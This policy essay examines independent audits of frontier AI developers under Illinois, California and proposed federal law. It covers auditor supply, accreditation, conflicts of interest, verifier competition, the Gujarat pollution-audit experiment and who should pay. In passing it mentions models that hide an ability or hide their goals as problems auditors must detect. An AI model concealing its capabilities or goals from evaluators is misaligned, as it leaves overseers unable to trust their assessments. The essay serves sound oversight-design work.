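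From 1 January 2028, Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* will require large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year. These are companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. California and New York also regulate frontier developers, but neither requires an audit, as the law firm Cooley points out.

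The Illinois auditor must be competent, which includes having employed or contracted with experts in frontier model safety. The auditor and the developer can't have a financial interest in each other. The developer can pay for the audit but can't make the fee depend on the result. It must provide all the material the auditor reasonably needs, though it can require the auditor to read it on site and can restrict note-taking. The lead auditor signs the final report, which lists the people who worked on it, their conflicts of interest and their methods. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy.

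These rules require auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but frontier AI has no agreed auditing standards yet. The act also doesn't define "financial interest", so it isn't clear whether Accenture's joint business group with Anthropic would disqualify Faculty, Accenture's AI business, from auditing Anthropic.

The act also covers only catastrophic risks, meaning single incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The definition includes cyberattacks only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. A model that helps a human hacker would apparently fall outside it, as would a chatbot that encourages self-harm.

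It is less clear how deep the audit must go. Most of the duties concern writing and following a safety framework, which an auditor could check mainly from documents and interviews. But the same section of the act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. To check that duty properly, an auditor would have to test whether the developer's safety claims are true. Two auditors could therefore do very different amounts of work and both claim to have met the requirement.

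According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, only the state's attorney general can enforce the act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company that just meets the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue.

California has instead regulated the auditors. Its governor signed two laws on 9 September 2026. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) sets up a voluntary scheme in which a state agency designates expert auditors as "independent verification organisations". Applicants must show that they have the technical staff, manage conflicts of interest and stay free of the audited company's control. They can charge market rates, but not fees that depend on the audit's result. The agency can suspend or remove them for reasons that include misleading reports, poor records and cybersecurity lapses.

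The second law, AB 1405, creates a register of auditors. From 2029, only registered auditors will be able to sell or carry out audits of the controls that an AI company needs to comply with state law. According to a summary on Mondaq, a site that republishes law firms' articles, the independence rules bar auditors from assessing their own earlier work. They also bar them from assigning anyone to an audit who was responsible for the subject of the audit at the audited company in the previous 12 months. Auditors have to keep their records for ten years. The public will be able to report misconduct through the register, according to CalMatters.

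Auditors register by describing their services, listing any qualifications they hold and supplying a written procedure, none of which tests their skill. The register also covers only audits connected to state law, so it might not cover a study of whether a model hides its goals.

An executive order of 18 September brought the start of both schemes forward to 2027. It also gave the agency until 16 November 2026 to work with outside experts and recommend whether designated verifiers should work inside frontier companies and check their risk assessments. If California adopts those ideas, its voluntary scheme could lead to a large amount of compulsory verification.

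Congress is considering a national scheme, the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced in July 2026 after publishing a discussion draft of an earlier version in June. That draft would have required large developers to hire a federally licensed verifier twice a year, according to *SB 813* (2026), an analysis that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote for California legislators. In September, six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord that provides for outside auditors, but nobody can enforce it.

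| Measure | Compulsory audits | Who can audit | What a bad auditor can lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois act | Yearly from 2028 | Any competent party without a financial interest | Future clients; there is no licence to lose |
| California SB 813 | None | Organisations that apply for designation | The designation |
| California AB 1405 | None | Registered auditors, from 2029 | Registration, with possible referral to the attorney general |
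| June 2026 federal draft | Twice a year | Licensed verifiers | The licence |

A federal law could add to this work and also replace some of it. Illinois will accept compliance with a federal regime if that regime requires independent audits at least as strict as the state's own.

### How many people the work needs

Suppose the Illinois act covers eight developers, and each needs one audit a year, which takes six people 12 weeks. That is 8 × 6 × 12 = 576 auditor-weeks a year, or 12 people working 48 weeks each. METR's team at Anthropic and Apollo Research's team at OpenAI have 12 people between them. Auditing each developer twice a year would take 24 people.

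This is a small workforce by most industries' standards. But if all eight developers wanted their audits in the same 12 weeks, the audits would require 48 people, many of whom would have less to do for the rest of the year. Evidence from financial auditing suggests that crowding audits together lowers their quality, so regulators should spread the deadlines across the year.

The legal minimum is also far below what wide coverage would take. The hypothetical developer from earlier would need 288 auditor-weeks to fully examine every surface after every change. Eight such companies would need 2,304 auditor-weeks, or 48 people working all year.

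Strict conflict-of-interest rules protect audit quality, but they exclude some experts from an already small pool of auditors. Many people with the right skills have worked at the companies that need auditing. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) warns that such people may still own shares they can't yet sell, or may later want a job at a company they assess.

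Accounting firms have many more people, but they mostly lack specialists who can tell whether a model is hiding an ability or whether a biological test is any good. Their consulting work can also create conflicts of interest. Koivula and Tlaie note that Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned millions from consulting for it and overlooked signs of fraud. Under AB 1405, licensed accountants in good standing automatically satisfy some of the independence and reporting rules. This will help them enter the market, but a licence isn't evidence of skill with AI.

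Business groups have cited the shortage of auditors to argue against compulsory audits. In a letter opposing AB 1405, the California Chamber of Commerce and three technology associations called the AI auditing industry "virtually non-existent". They had an interest in saying so, though Brundage and colleagues largely agreed. The argument can become circular, because lawmakers hesitate to require audits until there are auditors, and few people will train as auditors until somebody has to hire them. The long gap before the Illinois audits begin is a sensible way to break the circle, provided that auditors and regulators use the time to train people and write standards.

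### Four ways to enlarge the supply

Training new auditors takes time from experienced ones. If 20 experienced auditors each spend 30% of their time supervising two trainees, their own output falls to that of 14 people. Once the trainees finish, the group will have 60 trained auditors.

Sending the trainees out alone would raise coverage sooner, but a clean report would be weaker evidence unless readers knew who did the work. Suppose every surface has one serious problem, which an experienced auditor finds 80% of the time and a trainee 40%. The 20 experienced auditors, examining one surface each, would find 16 problems on average. With 40 trainees examining another 40 surfaces, the total would rise to 32, but the average chance of finding the problem on a surface would fall from 80% to 53%.

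#### A lead auditor with specialist subcontractors

Besides subcontracting, Brundage and colleagues recommend consortia, in which several organisations work together on one audit. An accounting firm could examine governance and hire separate specialists for hacking, biology and mental health. No organisation would need to employ every kind of expert, and a small specialist could work on many audits. The Illinois act allows this because it lets an auditor contract with technical experts instead of employing them.

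When specialists each audit one subject, there may be nobody responsible for the whole audit. Each may do good work while a risk that involves two subjects goes unexamined. Four subjects form six pairs, and each specialist will probably assume that someone else is examining the overlaps. The lead auditor may also be unable to judge a specialist's work, and their signature on the report helps only if they have checked the evidence behind it. The contract should therefore reserve time for examining the overlaps and pay a second specialist to review a sample of each subcontractor's work.

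#### Tiered accreditation

Brundage and colleagues also propose an accreditation programme with several tiers and separate endorsements for specialities. A newcomer might qualify to repeat a company's chatbot tests but not to lead an audit or examine how the company protects its model weights. New auditors could then start on simple work without claiming to be qualified for everything.

An entrance exam can keep out good auditors as well as bad ones. Suppose 100 people apply and 40 of them are competent.

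| Exam | Competent people who pass | Others who pass | Share of passes who are competent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 36 of 40 | 15 of 60 | 71% |
| Strict | 24 of 40 | 3 of 60 | 89% |

The strict exam gives better auditors on average than the easy one, but it excludes 16 competent people instead of 4. An easy exam makes sense for supervised work and a strict one for lead auditors. Having candidates find planted problems would be a better exam than having them answer questions about auditing, because it measures what auditors have to do.

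Tiers can mislead readers just as mixed assurance levels can, so the audit report should state which tier each part of the work required and which tier the person who did it held.

#### Academics with audit training

Universities employ experts in computer security, biology, psychology and statistics, and many of them have no commercial tie to a frontier developer. After training in confidentiality and record-keeping, they could review a test's design or repeat part of it.

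Academics are less suited to running whole audits. Universities reward original findings, while much of an audit is repeating other people's work. Students leave, and teaching may clash with a launch date. Some academics also rely on AI companies for grants or computing, which can influence them as much as a fee would. They would be most useful for short, well-defined tasks under a lead auditor, with full disclosure of their funding.

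#### Legal protection for good-faith auditors

Testing a safeguard can mean trying to break it, which may violate a company's terms of service or laws against hacking. Auditors may also fear that a company will sue over a critical report. Brundage and colleagues want "safe harbours", rules that protect good-faith safety research and auditing from legal action. Small organisations would benefit most because they can't afford a long lawsuit.

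But auditors who can't be sued for anything have less reason to be careful. Brundage and colleagues would therefore protect only auditors who follow established best practice, and they warn against leaving harmed people with no one to hold responsible. A reasonable rule would protect an auditor who carefully tests a safeguard and reports an unwelcome result, but not one who signs a favourable report without doing the work.

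Under SB 813, a court hearing a lawsuit over harm from an AI system can treat an audit as relevant, though not conclusive, evidence. This legal benefit gives developers a reason to commission audits, but it may also lead some to look for the cheapest audit that will persuade a court.

### The case for competing verifiers

Fathom, a non-profit that sponsored SB 813, argues that fixed rules can't keep up with AI. In its statement on the FRONTIER Act, Fathom (2026) describes a system in which the government sets one goal, the adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk, and licenses several organisations to check whether companies meet it. These verifiers compete and improve their methods, and the government can revoke the licence of any that does poor work.

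Competition could give new firms a reason to enter the market and let verifiers adopt better tests without waiting for Congress to change the law. It could also make companies less dependent on a single overworked auditor. Most of these advantages are real, especially in a field where testing methods change every few months.

However, companies choose the verifier, and many will prefer one that finds less. Audit reports can become evidence in lawsuits or help regulators find violations, as Cooley warns its clients, so a critical report can be expensive. Suppose one verifier reports 70% of serious problems and another reports 30%. If both have the same licence and write similar reports, a company has little reason to hire the first, and the second will grow faster. BSA, a software industry association, made a related complaint that SB 813 lacked adequate safeguards for the competence and credibility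 of the verifiers California designates.

Supporters reply that the government can revoke licences. Whether this works depends on how the government finds out about bad verifiers. Imagine a verifier that earns an extra $2 million a year by being lenient and would lose $10 million in future profits if it lost its licence. Leniency pays unless the chance of losing the licence is above

$2 million / $10 million = 20% a year.

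If the government acts only after a disaster, and there is a 2% chance each year that the verifier's clients cause one, the expected penalty is just $200,000. Serious accidents are too rare for penalties that follow them to deter leniency on their own. If inspectors check some of the verifier's files every year and have a 50% chance of spotting the leniency, the expected penalty rises to $5 million, and honesty becomes more profitable than leniency. Fathom itself wants the FRONTIER Act to give the government more ways to act before a catastrophe is imminent.

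The "auditor of auditors" that Brundage and colleagues propose, modelled on the PCAOB, could carry out these inspections. It wouldn't need to be large at first. If inspecting one audit takes ten weeks of one person's time, inspecting half of the eight Illinois audits would take 40 weeks a year, less than one full-time job. Finding qualified inspectors would be harder, since auditors want to hire the same people.

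The states' current plans don't go this far. California will investigate complaints and can remove auditors, but neither of its laws clearly requires regular inspections of completed audits. The Illinois act routinely gives officials only a redacted copy of each report, but an inspector would usually need the full report and the auditor's notes to judge the audit.

Revocation is also difficult when there are few verifiers. If four verifiers serve eight developers and one loses its licence, the other three must each take on a third more work. Regulators may tolerate a bad verifier because they can't do without it. After Andersen collapsed in 2002, only four accounting firms could audit most of the largest companies, and many people thought this made US prosecutors reluctant to charge KPMG over illegal tax shelters in 2005. Regulators could more easily use smaller penalties, such as fining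 a firm, barring an individual lead auditor or requiring a second auditor to check the firm's next report.

Competition would also work better if verifiers had to compete on accuracy. The inspecting body could plant problems in a set of models, give every verifier the same set, and publish how many problems each one found. Insurers and customers could then ask a developer why it chose the verifier with the worst score.

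### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how to stop auditors from pleasing their clients comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, which required many polluting factories to hire an outside environmental auditor every year. The auditor measured the factory's pollution and reported to the state regulator, but the factory chose the auditor and paid the fee.

Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement over two years at 473 factories. They randomly put about half of the factories under new rules and left the rest under the old ones. The new rules made four changes:

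- the researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random, so the factory couldn't choose;
- a central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee, higher than factories normally paid;
- independent technicians carried out *back-checks*, in which they returned to a random sample of factories and repeated the auditor's measurements;
- in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

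Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust), while the back-checks put the true figure at 59%. Even if every violation they reported was real, they reported only about 12% (7/59) of all violations. Many of their readings were just below the limit, which suggests that they invented or adjusted the numbers.

Auditors under the new rules were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory had met a pollution standard. Some auditors worked under both sets of rules at the same time. They reported more truthfully at the factories under the new rules but kept understating pollution at the others, so the improvement can't have come only from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

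The factories also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations compared with factories under the old rules, mostly because the worst polluters cut their emissions. This drop is modest relative to how much pollution varies between factories, but it shows that better audits changed companies' behavior as well as auditors' reports.

The researchers introduced most of the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. For example, random assignment might have achieved little without the back-checks, because a factory could still have bribed whichever auditor it was assigned.

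### What carries over to frontier AI

Gujarat already had many auditors and audits, and adding auditors with the same incentives would only have produced more false reports. This is a strong argument against measuring progress in AI auditing by the number of audits.

The lessons from Gujarat apply mainly to the second factor in audit quality, the chance that an auditor reports a problem once found. Measuring soot from a chimney is fairly routine, so the auditors there could probably have found most violations if they had wanted to. Serious problems in frontier models are harder to find. Suppose AI auditors have a 50% chance of finding a problem and a 60% chance of reporting it once found. Audit quality is the product of the two, 0.30. Changes like Gujarat's might raise the chance of reporting to 95% and quality to 0.475. Without better skills or access, auditors would still find only half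 the problems, so quality couldn't rise above 0.50.

Central payment should be the easiest change to copy, since it works with any number of companies. Random assignment is harder with few auditors. Imagine five qualified auditors and ten developers, with a 40% chance that any given auditor has a conflict of interest with any given developer. Each developer has about a 9% chance of being left with one eligible auditor or none:

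0.4⁵ + 5 × 0.6 × 0.4⁴ ≈ 0.087.

The chance that this happens to at least one of the ten companies is about 60%, and that company cannot be assigned an auditor at random. Assigning subcontractors at random would leave more options, because many more people are qualified to do one part of an audit than to lead it.

Random assignment also works less well when there are few companies to audit. An auditor in Gujarat who annoyed one factory could be assigned to hundreds of others. An AI auditor may be assigned to the same company again within a year or two, and may hope for research access in the meantime, so it still has a reason to stay on good terms with the company.

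Back-checks need the most adjustment. A technician can measure a chimney again soon after the auditor leaves, but repeating a three-month audit is expensive, and no instrument gives the true answer. Inspectors could instead repeat a random sample of the tests, interview a few of the same employees and plant known problems among the evidence. Paying auditors for accuracy would be risky until such checks are reliable, because auditors would concentrate on the parts inspectors could score.

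Gujarat's regulator could also order the worst-polluting factories to close. A truthful AI audit may change a company's behavior less if the only penalty is a fine the company can easily afford.

### Who should pay

Illinois and California both let the audited company choose and pay its auditor, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result. The auditor still has a large incentive to be lenient, because the next contract can depend on the result. Suppose an auditor earns $1 million a year from a client, and keeping that client would bring five more years of work. If a critical report cuts the chance of keeping the client from 90% to 40%, the auditor stands to lose 0.5 × $5 million = $2.5 million in expected revenue, even though this year's fee stays the same.

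There are three main alternatives to having the company pay.

| Who pays | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The audited company | Audits can start without a new institution | The auditor wants the client to hire it again |
| All developers, through a levy | No single company can reward or punish an auditor | Whoever runs the fund has great influence |
| Insurers | They lose money if an audit misses an expensive problem | They have little reason to care about losses above the policy's limit |
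| The state | Auditors have no commercial tie to the company | Budgets and priorities change with politics |

Koivula and Tlaie propose a version of the levy in which companies would pay perhaps 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. They estimate that this would raise roughly $10 million to $50 million from each leading company, based on total capital spending of $19 billion to $100 billion. Even the lower figure falls within the $7.2 million to $14.4 million that a basic audit of every system after every change would cost the invented developer. Under this plan, a shortage of trained people would probably limit audits before a shortage of money did.

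An independent non-profit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. It would set minimum qualifications, rotate assessors after a fixed period and give them a protected way to report interference, with penalties for companies that retaliate. These are good protections, but Koivula and Tlaie would have the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own body, start the fund and supply its initial money. Companies that joined voluntarily could also leave after a bad report. A legal duty to contribute would solve this, and US law offers a precedent by making listed companies and brokerage firms pay for the PCAOB. Anthropic has also suggested government or pooled funding for evaluators, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

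Insurers have long inspected the things they insure. After a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 business owners founded an association to inspect and insure boilers, which grew into the TÜV inspection companies. An insurer can offer lower premiums to companies with good audits, and it loses money when it misjudges a risk. But a flaw in a widely used AI model could cause losses in many places at once, which a boiler explosion doesn't. A $100 million policy also covers only a tenth of the $1 billion loss that counts as catastrophic in Illinois. The insurer would want audits that prevent ordinary claims, and unless courts can hold developers liable for losses above the policy's limit, nobody involved has a financial reason to pay for audits that go further. Koivula and Tlaie therefore also want stronger liability laws.

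State funding fits risks that insurers can't cover, such as biological weapons. It would also suit the body that inspects auditors, though the recent upheaval at the PCAOB shows that public bodies can also come under pressure.

A compulsory levy looks like the best way to pay for legally required audits, with an independent body assigning the lead auditor. Companies could still buy extra audits, as long as the reports stated who chose the auditor and who paid.

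Changing who pays wouldn't make auditors fully independent. Even an auditor that charges no fee risks losing access when that access depends on companies' goodwill, as METR's drafting of its Hugging Face report showed. The Illinois act partly addresses this by giving the auditor a legal right to the evidence, but the company can still choose a different auditor the following year.
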